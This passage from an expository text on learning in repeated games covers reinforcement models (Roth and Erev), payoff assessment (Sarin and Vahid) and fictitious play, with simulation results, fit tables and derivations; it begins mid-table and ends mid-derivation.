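| Slovenia | 500 | 1% | 501 | 531 |

The simulations put the countries in the right order, and the first two rounds show why. In Israel, 22 of the 60 demands were close to 500 and 17 were close to 600, and responders turned down only one of those 17. Asking for 600 was therefore almost as common as asking for 500 at the start and earned more, so in the typical simulation it overtook 500 by round 4. In Slovenia, 600 also earned more than 500 on average, but 36 of the 60 demands were close to 500 and only 12 were close to 600. In most simulations, 600 had still not caught up after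 1,000 rounds. The fit for Japan is weaker. Most simulations did not reproduce the upward shift there by round 10, partly because the shortened list rounded a demand of 550 down to 500.

In the best shot game, player 1 provided nothing in about 59% of the first two rounds when players knew each other's payoffs, against 33% when they knew only their own. Simulations that started from these rates reached 78% and 52% by round 10, and 93% and 86% by round 100. The learning rule was the same in both conditions, so Roth and Erev suggest that knowing the other side's payoffs mainly changes people's first choices rather than the way they learn. They make the same suggestion, which they call speculative, about differences between countries. But when the real players knew each other's payoffs, every player 1 learned to provide nothing before round 10, which is faster than the model allows, so the extra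 knowledge may have helped them later on as well.

The market simulations also moved in the right direction but too slowly. By round 10, simulated buyers bid the highest price between 8% of the time (United States) and 38% (Israel), while real buyers did so between almost 40% and over 70% of the time. By round 100, the simulated shares were between 67% and 77%. In the basic model, players learn only from their own payoffs, and most buyers earn nothing in any given round, so they would hardly learn at all. Roth and Erev therefore added the assumption that every buyer's propensity for the winning bid rises a little after each round, since everyone in the experiment heard the winning price.

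### Why the ultimatum game is different, and when to stop the clock

Roth and Erev also ran simulations from random starting propensities to see how much depended on the games themselves. In the market game, buyers quickly converged on the highest price. In the best shot game, the median probability that player 1 provided nothing was above 90% by round 300 in all three versions of the model. In the ultimatum game, proposers typically stayed far from the equilibrium demand of 900.

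The difference comes from how much each side loses by a mistake. When a responder rejects a demand for 900 tokens, she loses only 100, so her propensity to accept such demands grows slowly. The proposer gets nothing, whereas a more moderate demand might have earned her more than half the tokens. Proposers therefore stop making very high demands before responders have learned to accept them, and once such demands are rare, responders have few chances to learn. On this account, proposers may settle for moderate demands without any concern for fairness, although the model doesn't explain why responders reject high demands in the first place.

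The versions of the model were hardly distinguishable until about round 10,000, far beyond the length of any experiment, but they differed over much longer runs. After 100,000 rounds from random starts, 900 was the most common demand in only 5 of 100 simulations of the cutoff version. In the version with experimentation and forgetting, the most common demand was 800 in 80 simulations and 900 in 12. Roth and Erev ran five simulations of this version for a million rounds, and all five converged on 900.

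Roth and Erev conclude that one should judge learning models on the "intermediate term", which begins when the learning curve flattens out, in these simulations after some tens of rounds. This is partly because real economic situations seldom last long enough for the long run to matter. None of the annual labour markets that Roth had studied went fifty years without a change large enough to make it a different game. They also argue that we have less reason to trust any model once learning has become slow. A model can leave out weak influences while behaviour is changing quickly, but once behaviour is barely changing, those influences may determine its direction. They compare this to coastal erosion, which may eventually turn every coast into a sandy beach, but if it is slow, a volcano or a steady build-up of sediment may change the outcome first.

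This is a good argument against judging a model by its long-run limit, but the evidence in the 1995 paper is thin. The experiments lasted ten rounds and the first two supplied the models' starting points, so the models had to account for only eight rounds of change in three games. Roth and Erev also didn't measure how well any rival theory of learning fit the data.

### Twelve games with mixed equilibria

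Their next study, the 1998 collection of long experiments with mixed equilibria, was a much harder test. Erev and Roth assembled twelve games, including a new experiment of their own. Suppes and Atkinson had run four of them, for 200 or 210 rounds and with no money at stake. The new experiment reused one of those payoff tables for 500 rounds, with 0.1 shekel for each win. David Malcolm and Bernhardt Lieberman's zero-sum game of 1965 lasted 200 rounds. Barry O'Neill's game of 1987 had four actions per player and lasted 105 rounds, and two games that Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel published in 1992 had five actions each and lasted 120. Jack Ochs's three games of 1995 had the payoff table

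| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | $X$, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

with $X$ equal to 9, 4 or 1. Ochs's players decided how often to choose A in the next ten plays, so their 560 or 640 rounds contained only 56 or 64 decisions.

The one-parameter model is the basic model with equal starting propensities, so its only parameter is their strength. The three-parameter model adds experimentation and forgetting. Erev and Roth simulated each experiment, averaged the choices over blocks of rounds, and looked for the single set of parameters that minimised the mean squared deviation (MSD) between the simulated and observed frequencies. They also fitted a four-parameter version of fictitious play. The table gives the MSD multiplied by 100, so a score of 1.00 means a typical error of ten percentage points.

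| Game | Reinforcement, one parameter | Reinforcement, three parameters | Fictitious play, four parameters | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppes and Atkinson, 200 rounds | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 7.18 |
| Suppes and Atkinson, 210 rounds | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 6.91 |
| The same, another game, payoffs known | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 7.60 |
| The same game, payoffs unknown | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 7.30 |
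| The same game, new experiment | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 6.12 |
| Malcolm and Lieberman | 2.27 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 2.11 |
| O'Neill | 1.81 | 0.72 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Rapoport and Boebel, win 10, lose 6 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Rapoport and Boebel, win 15, lose 1 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Ochs, $X = 9$ | 2.71 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.24 |
| Ochs, $X = 4$ | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.48 | 1.37 |
| Ochs, $X = 1$ | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
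| **Mean** | **1.00** | **0.59** | **0.71** | **3.57** |

The equilibrium scores are the ones recalculated by Rajiv Sarin and Farshid Vahid, who later fitted a different model to the same games. The recalculated scores differ very slightly from the originals.

On average, equilibrium predictions are off by about 19 percentage points, the one-parameter model's by 10 and the three-parameter model's by a little under 8. To check whether the good fit came only from tuning the parameters to these data, Erev and Roth also predicted each game with parameters estimated from the other eleven. The one-parameter model's score hardly changed, at 1.02. When they fitted the parameters separately to each game, its score improved to 0.68 and the three-parameter model's to 0.35. A starting strength estimated from some games therefore works well for others, although the best value differs between games.

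The one-parameter model beats equilibrium overall only because of the five games with Suppes and Atkinson's design, where equilibrium does terribly. In the other seven games, equilibrium does better in six and has the lower average score, 1.12 against 1.50. The three-parameter model is stronger evidence for reinforcement, because it averages 0.86 on those seven games and beats equilibrium in five of them.

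Equilibrium may predict play well in some of these games because its prediction is close to an even mixture of actions. In Ochs's games, the row player's equilibrium probability of choosing A is 0.5 whatever $X$ is, while the column player's falls from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.1 as $X$ rises from 1 to 4 to 9. The error of the equilibrium prediction rises over the same games from 0.44 to 1.37 to 2.24. Similarly, Erev, Roth and Slonim (2016) found that in randomly drawn two-action constant-sum games, play was closer to equilibrium when the equilibrium was closer to equal probabilities. How badly equilibrium appears to do therefore depends a good deal on which games researchers study.

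The comparison with fictitious play is much closer. The three-parameter reinforcement model has the lower score in ten of the twelve games despite having one fewer parameter, but the means differ by less than one percentage point of typical error. Most of that difference comes from O'Neill's game and two of Ochs's. This is too little evidence to show that players ignore what their opponents do.

### When payoffs are losses

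Since the ratio rule can't handle negative scores, Erev and Roth subtracted the lowest possible payoff $x_{\min}$ in the one-parameter model, so the chosen action's score rises by $x - x_{\min}$. The worst payoff leaves the score unchanged, and any other payoff raises it. Adding the same amount to every payoff therefore doesn't change the predictions. For example, Rapoport and Boebel's two games both become a game where a win is worth 16 and a loss is worth 0. In the experiments, the change in payoffs had no significant effect on what people chose.

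*The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs* (Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth, 1999) describes a different result from a simpler task, which Bereby-Meyer and Erev had published in 1998. People guessed 500 times which of two events would occur, and one of them occurred 70% of the time. One group earned 4 points for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, another earned 2 or lost 2, and a third earned 0 or lost 4. A correct guess was worth 4 points more than a wrong one in every group, so the one-parameter model predicts no difference between the groups. Yet the group that could not lose points guessed the common event significantly less often than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

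A moving reference point can explain this. The chosen action's propensity now changes according to $x - \rho$, where the reference point $\rho$ works much like an aspiration level. It starts at zero and follows the player's payoffs:

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = W\rho + (1-W)x.$$

In the version that Erev and Roth estimated in 1996, the reference point moves 2% of the way towards a payoff below it and 1% of the way towards a payoff above it. Propensities cannot fall below a tiny positive minimum. At the start, with payoffs of 4 and 0, guessing the common event adds 2.8 to its propensity on average and guessing the rare one adds 1.2, so both propensities grow. With payoffs of 2 and −2, the averages are 0.8 and −0.8, so the propensity to guess the rare event soon becomes small.

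Erev and colleagues then tested whether the effect also appears in games. They had 28 pairs of students play a constant-sum game for 500 rounds, with payoffs of either 1 and 0 or 0.5 and −0.5. The students chose the action with the better average record in earlier rounds 63.2% of the time in the first condition and 67.9% in the second. The difference is small and barely statistically significant, but it is in the direction the reference point predicts.

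The model fails when payoffs are further from zero. If a correct guess paid 104 and a wrong one 100, the reference point would take more than 100 rounds to catch up, and by then the large early payoffs would outweigh everything else. The model predicts almost random guessing after 500 rounds, even if one of the two events always occurs. Erev and colleagues tried a milder version with 28 students, paying some 6 or 2 points and others −2 or −6. The model predicts much slower learning in the first group, but the two groups hardly differed, and both learned at about the pace of the earlier group that earned 4 or 0. So faster learning from losses can't be the whole explanation.

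Players may set their first reference point at the worst possible payoff unless zero is also possible. To test this, Erev and colleagues added 50 rounds that paid zero whatever the person did. The added rounds made no significant difference between the two groups, even when people were told only what they had earned. But each of these groups had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

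They also looked for a single model that could account for all of these results. Re-estimating the parameters wasn't enough, because the values that produced equally fast learning from payoffs of 2 and 6 and from payoffs of −6 and −2 also removed most of the effect near zero. One new version speeds up both forgetting and the movement of the reference point when payoffs are consistently above or consistently below that point. It divides the average gap between payoff and reference point by the variability of that gap to get $\Delta$, then raises the forgetting factor $1-\varphi$ to the power $|\Delta|$. With payoffs of 2 and 6, $\Delta$ is large at the start, so the reference point catches up quickly.

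Erev and colleagues fitted this version to nine guessing tasks and then used it to predict the twelve games of the 1998 study, where it scored 0.71 (lower is better). That is impressive for a model fitted only to people making decisions alone, since the models fitted to those twelve games scored between 0.59 and 1.00. On the new constant-sum game, however, it scored 0.49, while the re-estimated original scored 0.29. A simpler model based on average payoffs, with an added tendency to avoid the action that has lost more often, did best on the guessing tasks and the new game but scored 0.95 on the twelve games. How people treat losses remains an open question, because Erev and colleagues devised both models after seeing the guessing data.

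### Where the process ends up

Theorists have also worked out where the basic model goes if play continues for ever. The average change in the probability of action $k$ is approximately

$$E[\Delta p_k] \approx \frac{p_k\,(U_k - \bar U)}{Q},$$

where $Q$ is the sum of the player's propensities and the other symbols mean what they did for Cross's rule. This is the replicator equation again, except that the steps get smaller as $Q$ grows.

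The shrinking steps protect her from getting stuck on a bad action. Suppose that Up always pays 0.5 and that the player starts with a propensity of 1 for each of two actions. The chance that she chooses Up in every one of the first $n$ rounds is

$$\frac{6}{(n+2)(n+3)},$$

which is about 4% after 10 rounds and 0.06% after 100, and tends to zero. Under Cross's rule with the largest step size, the chance that she would never try Down was 0.29. In the urn model, the probability of Down falls so slowly that she is certain to try it sooner or later.

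Trying every action doesn't guarantee that she settles on the best one, and it took some time to prove that she does. Hopkins and Posch (2003) explain in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* that several published arguments relied on theorems that don't apply where a player chooses one action with certainty. Alan Beggs showed in 2002 that someone deciding alone cannot converge to an inferior action. He also proved that players in games eventually abandon dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. In constant-sum games, he showed, they end up playing a Nash equilibrium. Medical statisticians had already reached the result for a single decision-maker by another route. In a scheme for clinical trials, doctors draw a ball from an urn to choose each patient's treatment and add another of the same colour if the treatment works.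 In the long run, they assign everyone to the treatment with the highest success rate.

Hopkins and Posch extended the analysis to all games with finitely many actions. If all payoffs are positive and players start with some propensity for every action, play has zero probability of converging to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium, or to an equilibrium that is unstable under a version of the replicator dynamics. An example of such an unstable equilibrium is the mixed equilibrium of a game in which two drivers care only about keeping to the same side of the road. The theorem doesn't guarantee that play converges.

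Ianni considered strict equilibria, in which each player would lose by switching to another action. If play starts close enough to one, the replicator path leads there quickly, and the probability that the players stay near that path approaches 1 as their experience grows. When a game has several strict equilibria, early luck and starting propensities may therefore determine which one the players reach.

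Small changes to the rule can invalidate these results. The economist Brian Arthur used a version that rescales the propensities after each round so that their total grows by a fixed amount $C$. Its average motion also follows the replicator equation, but Hopkins and Posch describe a game with payoffs of 1 and 2 in which both players have a dominant action but may converge on other actions if $C$ is below 1. The theorems also require the steps to shrink over time, which forgetting prevents, and experimentation keeps players from ever settling on a single action. The guarantees therefore hold for the basic model but not for the version with forgetting and experimentation, which came closest to what people did in the twelve games.

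## The view that scores are estimates of what an action pays

A running total rises every time an action pays anything, so an action can earn a high score by paying well or simply by being a frequent choice. Sarin and Vahid (1999), in *Payoff Assessments without Probabilities*, proposed a score that depends only on how well the action pays. The player keeps a payoff assessment for each action, which is her estimate of what it will earn her. If she chooses action $k$ and earns $x$, then

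$$q_k \to q_k + \theta(x - q_k), \qquad q_j \to q_j \ \text{ for every other action } j,$$

where $\theta$ is a step size between 0 and 1. If she expected 0.5 and earned 1, a step size of 0.2 raises her estimate to 0.6. She then chooses whichever action has the highest score. This is Bush and Mosteller's linear formula again, with a score in place of the probability and the payoff in place of the target.

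Like Roth and Erev's player, Sarin and Vahid's uses only her realised payoffs, so she need not know the payoff table or even that she is playing a game. But she always chooses the action that looks best to her, while Roth and Erev's player chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to her scores. Sarin and Vahid wanted to keep the usual assumption in economics that people maximise something, but drop the assumption that people assign probabilities to their opponents' actions.

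The updating rule has several names. In *Evaluating generalizability and parameter consistency in learning models*, Yechiam and Busemeyer (2008) call it the delta rule, the name psychologists use for it in models of neural networks, and they call the gap $x - q_k$ the prediction error. In computer science it is the simplest case of Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error what each action is worth in each situation, or "state". Q-learning normally adds the value of the state that an action leads to. If there is only one state and the player cares only about the current payoff, that term drops out, leaving Sarin and Vahid's rule. In *Stochastic adaptive learning with committed players in games with strict Nash equilibria*, Funai (2023) accordingly groups their model with the "individual Q-learning" that David Leslie and Edmund Collins studied in 2005.

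### When a payoff counts as bad news

Suppose Row starts with a score of 0.5 for each action, uses a step size of 0.2, and chooses by the logit rule with a precision of 5. The same four rounds as before give the following results.

| Round | Row's action | Realised payoff | Score of Up | Score of Down | Probability of Up afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.622 |
| 2 | Down | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.622 |
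| 3 | Up | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| 4 | Down | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.475 |

The payoff of zero in round 3 lowers the probability of Up from 0.622 to 0.475, whereas it changed nothing in the basic running-total model. Here a payoff raises an action's score if it exceeds the current estimate and lowers the score if it falls short, so the score also serves as an aspiration level for that action. Down's payoffs in rounds 2 and 4 equaled Row's estimate, so they had no effect. The logit rule also handles losses without special treatment.

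Up and Down have both paid 0.5 on average, yet Row ends up leaning slightly towards Down because the bad payoff from Up came after the good one. In reverse order, the same rounds would have left her with a 0.525 probability of choosing Up. After an action has paid $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its score is

$$q = (1-\theta)^n q(0) + \theta\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-\theta)^{n-i}x_i,$$

where $q(0)$ is the starting score. Each payoff therefore loses influence as later ones arrive. With a step size of 0.2, it loses half its influence after about three more choices of the same action, and with a step size of 0.01, after about 69. The score of an action she isn't choosing stays exactly where it was, however long ago she last tried it.

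### Totals against averages

The difference between a total and an estimate matters most when a player has chosen some actions much more often than others. Suppose Up always pays 0.4 and Down always pays 0.5, and that by chance she has chosen Up 30 times and Down 10 times. If both propensities started at 1, they are now 13 and 6, and the ratio rule gives Up a probability of 0.68. Her estimates would be about 0.4 and 0.5, and the logit rule with a precision of 5 would give Up a probability of 0.38. With running totals, she will eventually come to favor Down, because each choice of Down adds more to its propensity than each choice of Up adds to its own, but the change is slow.

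If both actions pay the same, a running total never corrects the imbalance. Suppose both always pay 1 and both propensities start at 1. This is a classic urn problem, in which the probability of Up settles in the long run to a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Two people who learn in the same way could therefore end up behaving completely differently, even though their choices don't affect their payoffs. With estimates and the logit rule, both scores approach 1 and both people end up choosing each action half the time.

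Erev and colleagues point out that models combining average payoffs with the logit rule can predict worse choices in an easier task. In their guessing task with payoffs of 4 and 0, guessing the common event earned 1.6 points more on average than guessing the rare one. If one action always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, the difference is only 1, so the model predicts that people will eventually choose the better action less often than in the noisy guessing task, even though the choice is trivially easy. Erev and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the scores by a running measure of how much payoffs vary.

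How quickly people discount old payoffs is also unclear. A player who weights all of an action's payoffs equally uses a step size of $1/n$ for the $n$th payoff, so she becomes less responsive with experience, whereas a fixed step size keeps her equally responsive. *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games* (Mookherjee and Sopher, 1997) found that in constant-sum games of 40 rounds, simple averages of earnings explained choices better than averages over the last five rounds.

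### Always choosing the highest score

Under Sarin and Vahid's original choice rule, a player always picks the action with the highest score, so Row's four rounds could not have happened. Up had the higher score after round 1, and she would have chosen it again in round 2. A player following this rule switches only when payoffs below her expectations bring her current action's score below another's. If Up gives 0.6 every time and she expects 0.5 from Down, she will never find out that Down gives 1. She gets stuck because she never revises her estimate of Down, whereas under Cross's rule she gets stuck because rewards have driven the probability of Up towards 1.

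Over a very long time, this choice rule also makes her extremely cautious. Vostroknutov (2007), in *Non-Probabilistic Decision Making with Memory Constraints*, considers someone who faces the same random payoffs in every round and remembers only recent ones. She ends up with the action whose worst payoff is highest, even if its average is poor. Suppose Up pays 1 nine times out of ten and otherwise 0, while Down always pays 0.3. With a step size of 0.2, six zeros in a row take Up's score from 1 to 0.26. She then switches to Down, whose score stays at 0.3, so she never goes back. If she instead averages all her past payoffs and occasionally chooses another action by mistake, she eventually chooses the action with the highest average payoff, apart from those mistakes.

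We can infer little about play in the laboratory from such results because, as Vostroknutov notes, the process can take an extremely long time. With a step size of 0.01, Up's score would fall from 1 to below 0.3 only after 120 payoffs of zero in a row.

Many later versions of the model add random shocks to the scores just before each choice. Sarin and Vahid interpreted these shocks as passing moods. They affect what the player chooses but not what she remembers. If the shocks follow an extreme value distribution, the player chooses by the logit rule. *Learning to Choose with Categories* (Jehiel and Satpathy, 2024) uses logit choice in this way to model someone who groups similar options and keeps one estimate for each group.

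Shocks also matter for games with a mixed equilibrium. Leslie and Collins, in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, show that players who learn the values of their actions cannot generally play a Nash equilibrium. Correct estimates give a player no reason to choose her actions in the proportions that a mixed equilibrium requires. With logit choice, play can settle at a nearby point where each player's probabilities follow from the true expected payoffs. If Row and Column have a precision of 5, Row chooses Up 56% of the time at that point and Column chooses Left 36%, compared with 50% and 33% in the Nash equilibrium. Row chooses the action with her largest payoff more often than in the Nash equilibrium, as people do in experiments.

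### The twelve games again

In 2001 Sarin and Vahid published a re-analysis of the twelve games that Erev and Roth had collected. Their simulated players never randomized, even though these games have only mixed equilibria. Sarin and Vahid drew each player's starting scores at random from the range between the lowest and highest possible payoffs, so all actions were equally likely in round 1. They estimated only the step size, and the best value for all twelve games together was 0.01.

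With that value, the mean squared deviation (times 100) averaged 0.92, compared with 1.00 for the one-parameter running total. When Sarin and Vahid predicted each game with a step size estimated from the other eleven games, the two models had nearly equal deviations, at 1.01 and 1.02. The three-parameter running total and four-parameter fictitious play still had much lower deviations, at 0.59 and 0.71 respectively.

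Payoff assessment's advantage over the one-parameter running total depends on a single game, Malcolm and Lieberman's zero-sum game, where payoff assessment scored 0.52 and the running total 2.27. The running total did better in seven of the other eleven games, including all five with Suppes and Atkinson's design. Without Malcolm and Lieberman's game, it would have had the lower average, 0.88 against 0.95.

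The starting scores matter at least as much as the choice between the two models. Sarin and Vahid tried five other ways of drawing these scores, and all five improved the fit, with averages between 0.71 and 0.91. The best one used a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation of the payoffs. They reasonably took these improvements as a sign that their result was not luck. But the improvements also mean that an assumption about what players expect before they have any experience can change the fit by 0.21, far more than the 0.08 difference between the models.

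No single step size suited every game, either. When Sarin and Vahid fitted each game separately, the average score fell to 0.43, and the best step sizes ranged from 0.004 to 0.979. A player with a step size of 0.979 expects an action to pay almost exactly what it paid last time, while one with a step size of 0.004 hardly changes her expectations over a hundred choices. A parameter that varies this much is hard to regard as a stable fact about how people learn.

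Sarin and Vahid also doubted that models should be judged by averages over blocks of rounds, because the ranking of two models can depend on how long the blocks are. They instead counted the rounds in which the observed choices differed significantly from each model's predictions. In Erev and Roth's own 500-round experiment, payoff assessment had 42 such rounds for the row players and 48 for the column players. The running total had 52 and 46, and equilibrium had 153 and 219. But in O'Neill's 105-round game, equilibrium had only 9 such rounds for the row players, while each learning model had about 30.

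None of this shows that individual players always choose the action with the highest score. The tests use the share of players choosing each action, and a group of people who randomize can produce the same shares as a group who never randomize but start with different expectations.

### The same people in different tasks

Yechiam and Busemeyer studied individuals who had no opponent and repeatedly chose between two buttons with fixed but unknown payoff distributions. In one task, one button always paid 10, while the other paid 20 nine times out of ten and otherwise lost about 90. Each person did three such tasks, so Yechiam and Busemeyer could estimate her parameters from one task and use them to predict her choices in another.

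One study compared the delta rule with a running total that fades over time, as in Roth and Erev's model with forgetting. Both models used logit choice and had three parameters. The fading total fitted the choices in a given task better, but it predicted the same person's choices in a new task less well, and its parameters were less consistent from task to task.

Yechiam and Busemeyer suspected that the fading total fits well because it is more flexible, since the scores of both buttons change in every round. If payoffs are mostly positive, a button's score rises when a person chooses it and falls when she doesn't, so it partly reflects her recent choices. This helps predict the next choice of anyone who tends to repeat herself, whether or not she is learning from payoffs. A good fit for the fading total may therefore be evidence of habit as much as of reinforcement.

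### Sharing a cost without knowing the game

Payoff assessment did best in a setting where players knew almost nothing about the game. *Learning under limited information* (Chen and Khoroshilov, 2003) used data from an experiment by Yan Chen in which two players shared the cost of producing something. In each of 150 rounds, each player chose how much to demand, from 1 to 12 units. Players knew only which demands they could make, their own past demands and what those had earned.

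Producing $Q$ units cost $Q^2$, and each unit was worth 16.1 to player 1 and 20.1 to player 2. Under average-cost pricing, the players divided the total cost in proportion to their demands, so if they demanded $q_1$ and $q_2$, player 1 paid $q_1(q_1+q_2)$. Under serial pricing, the player with the smaller demand paid half the cost of producing that amount for both players, which is $2q_1^2$ if player 1 demanded less, and the other player paid the rest. The equilibrium demands of players 1 and 2 were 4 and 8 under average-cost pricing, and 4 and 6 under serial pricing.

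Chen and Khoroshilov compared payoff assessment with a running total and a simplified version of experience-weighted attraction (EWA), a model that combines reinforcement with beliefs. They estimated the parameters from some of the fixed pairs, then predicted the whole path of play for the remaining pairs and for groups whose members changed partners every round. The table gives the MSD of these predictions when both players could change their demands every round.

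| Model | Serial, fixed pairs | Serial, changing partners | Average-cost, fixed pairs | Average-cost, changing partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff assessment | 0.512 | 0.621 | 0.886 | 0.898 |
| Simplified EWA | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.880 | 0.884 |
| Running total | 0.778 | 0.795 | 0.877 | 0.885 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.916 |

These scores are on a different scale from the ones for the twelve games, because they add up the squared errors over all twelve demands for each individual choice. A model that gave the player's actual demand a probability of 0.32 in every round, and divided the rest equally among the other demands, would score about 0.5. A probability of 0.20 would give a score of 0.70, and 0.16 would give about 0.77. Even the best model was therefore far from accurate in predicting what a particular player would do next.

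Under serial pricing with fixed pairs, payoff assessment had the best (lowest) score for nine of the eleven pairs. For one of the other two, it scored 1.008, worse than guessing. Its advantage over EWA disappeared in one variant of the serial game, in which partners changed and player 2 could change her demand only every five rounds. The two models scored 0.726 and 0.727 in that variant.

Serial pricing is easy to learn because a player's payoff does not depend on how far the other player's demand exceeds her own. If player 1 demands 4 units, she gains 32.4 whenever player 2 demands 4 or more. One try is nearly enough to learn a demand's payoff, which may be why the best step size was as high as 0.8. Once player 1 has settled on a demand, player 2 faces a stable problem too. A payoff-assessment player quickly drops demands with low payoffs, while a player who uses running totals keeps reinforcing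 any demand with a positive payoff. Real players also approached equilibrium much faster than the running-total model predicted.

Under average-cost pricing, player 1's payoff from a demand of 4 falls from 32.4 to 0.4 as player 2's demand rises from 4 to 12. Whenever one player experiments, the other's payoffs change, which may prompt her to experiment too. Her record of what each demand earned soon goes out of date, and play did not converge. To fit these data, the payoff assessment model needed shocks of up to 50 points in either direction, compared with 3 under serial pricing, which makes its predictions close to random choice. Chen and Khoroshilov suggest that real players change their demands in directions and by amounts that depend on what they have been earning, rather than at random. None of the three models includes this.

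The way Chen and Khoroshilov set up the two losing models makes the ranking under serial pricing less decisive. Their running total used the logit rule instead of Roth and Erev's ratio rule. First-round payoffs averaged about 200 points, and at the estimated precision of 0.008, a demand that paid 200 three times in a row would have a probability of about 92% if the player had tried nothing else. The logit rule alone does not explain the gap, since payoff assessment with logit choice still scored 0.535 for the fixed pairs. But for both the running total and EWA, raising the precision kept improving the fit, and Chen and Khoroshilov stopped only when the exponentials became too large for the computer. They could have gone further by subtracting the highest score from every score, which leaves the logit probabilities unchanged.

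The EWA model normally uses forgone payoffs, which these players could not know. Chen and Khoroshilov replaced them with the player's own running estimates and cut the model to three parameters, so it no longer contained the running total as a special case. At the values that fitted best under serial pricing, this version adds up each demand's estimated payoffs across rounds, whether or not the player chose that demand. Its results therefore test accumulated estimates against current ones, not EWA as Camerer and Ho designed it.

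## The view that players learn about their opponents, and the model that combines both

Players in most experiments know more than those in Chen's cost-sharing experiment, who could learn only from their own earnings. A player who has the payoff table and sees what her opponent chose can work out what each of her other actions would have earned, and it would be strange if she ignored this.

Zhu, Walsh and Hsu (2012) used a patent race game in *Neuroeconomic Measures of Social Decision-Making Across the Lifespan*. Two players each choose how much of an endowment to invest. Whoever invests more wins a prize worth 10, and both keep whatever they didn't invest. A player who invests all 5 of her units and wins earns 10, whether her opponent invested 0 or 4. If the opponent invested 0, she could have earned 14 by investing only 1 unit, but if the opponent invested 4, she could not have done better.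 A model that learns only from realised payoffs makes the same update after both rounds.

A model based on realised payoffs does worst when few players earn anything. In a beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins a prize. In the only equilibrium, everyone picks 0. In the experiments that Camerer, Ho and Chong analyse in *Behavioural Game Theory*, choices began around the middle of the range, but by round 5 half the players were choosing numbers from 1 to 10. The model predicts much slower movement, because all but the winner earn nothing. But a player who compares her number with the winning one can see straight away that she should go lower.

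### Fictitious play and its variants

The oldest version of belief learning is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951 as an explanation of how players could arrive at an equilibrium. He imagined a player simulating the game in her head, hence the name. She keeps a count $n_h$ for each of her opponent's actions $h$ and adds 1 to it whenever the opponent chooses $h$. Her belief that the opponent will choose $h$ next is that action's share of the total count, and the expected payoff of her own action $k$ is

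$$E_k = \sum_h \frac{n_h}{N}\,u(k,h), \qquad N = \sum_h n_h,$$

where $u(k,h)$ is what $k$ earns against $h$. She then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. The counts may start above zero. Prior counts of 1 and 1, for example, have the same effect as having already seen the opponent choose each action once.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that beliefs formed in this way approach an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, though Lloyd Shapley later found a different kind of game where they cycle forever. The beliefs also approach an equilibrium in two-player games where each player has two actions, such as the one between Row and Column. People often settle somewhere else, which counts against fictitious play as a description of how they play. In *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012) left fictitious play out of their comparison of learning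 models because other theories had already described average play in their twelve games much better than Nash equilibrium did.

Fictitious play also gives the first round as much weight as the latest one, so after 300 rounds a player would be slow to adjust her beliefs if her opponent changed tactics. Weighted fictitious play corrects this by multiplying every count by a number $\varphi$ between 0 and 1 before adding the new observation. The rule is the same as ordinary fictitious play when $\varphi = 1$, and when $\varphi = 0$ the player expects her opponent to repeat his last action. Economists name this last assumption after Augustin Cournot, who used it in a model of competing firms in 1838. If Row starts with no prior counts and Column plays Left once and then Right three times, Row's belief that Column will play Left next is 0.25 if $\varphi = 1$, 0.07 if $\varphi = 0.5$ and 0 if $\varphi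 = 0$.

Cheung and Friedman (1997), in *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games*, estimated a model of this kind separately for each player. Some players had long memories, as in fictitious play, others responded only to the last round, and the rest were in between. A single set of parameters for all players fitted significantly worse and sometimes led to wrong conclusions.

If the model required a player always to pick the best reply to her belief, a single choice of any other action would refute it. In stochastic fictitious play, she instead chooses by a noisy rule such as the logit rule, with expected payoffs as the scores. If Row starts with prior counts of 1 and 1 and has a precision of 5, the four rounds of the small game give the following results.

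| Round | Row's action | Column's action | Counts of Left and Right | Expected payoff of Up | Expected payoff of Down | Probability of Up afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | Left | 2, 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.924 |
| 2 | Down | Right | 2, 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.777 |
| 3 | Up | Right | 2, 3 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.622 |
| 4 | Down | Right | 2, 4 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

Row's probability of Up ends at exactly 0.5 because her belief in Left has reached 1/3, the equilibrium value at which her two actions are equally good. Without the prior counts, her belief would be 1/4 and her probability of Up would be 0.35. Her own choices don't affect these numbers. If she had chosen Down in all four rounds and Column had played the same actions, the last four columns would be the same.

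### Why beliefs can be rewritten as scores

Belief learning looks like a different kind of mental activity from reinforcement, since the player thinks about her opponent rather than about her own actions. But we can rewrite it as a rule for updating scores. Let $N(t)$ be the total count after round $t$, and suppose the opponent chooses $h_t$ in that round. Multiplying an action's expected payoff by the total count gives

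$$N(t)\,E_k(t) = \sum_h n_h(t)\,u(k,h).$$

In weighted fictitious play, every old count shrinks by the factor $\varphi$ and the count of $h_t$ then rises by 1. The sum on the right therefore shrinks by the same factor and rises by $u(k,h_t)$, while the total count becomes $\varphi N(t-1) + 1$. Dividing by the new total gives

$$E_k(t) = \frac{\varphi N(t-1)\,E_k(t-1) + u(k,h_t)}{\varphi N(t-1)+1}.$$

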